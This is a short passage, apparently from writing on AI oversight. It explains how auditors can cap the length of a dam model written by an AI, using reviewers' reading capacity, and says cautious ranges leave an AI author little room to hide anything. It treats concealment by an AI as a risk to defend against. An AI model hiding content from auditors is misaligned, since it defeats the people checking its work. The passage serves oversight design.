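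An auditor can use such figures to limit the model's length. If two people have ten days, each can read 200 lines a day, and both must read everything, the model can have at most 2,000 lines. An AI author can still describe a complicated dam within that limit by giving cautious ranges instead of details. A full account of the gate's motor might take several pages, but a range of possible opening times takes one line and leaves very little room to hide anything.
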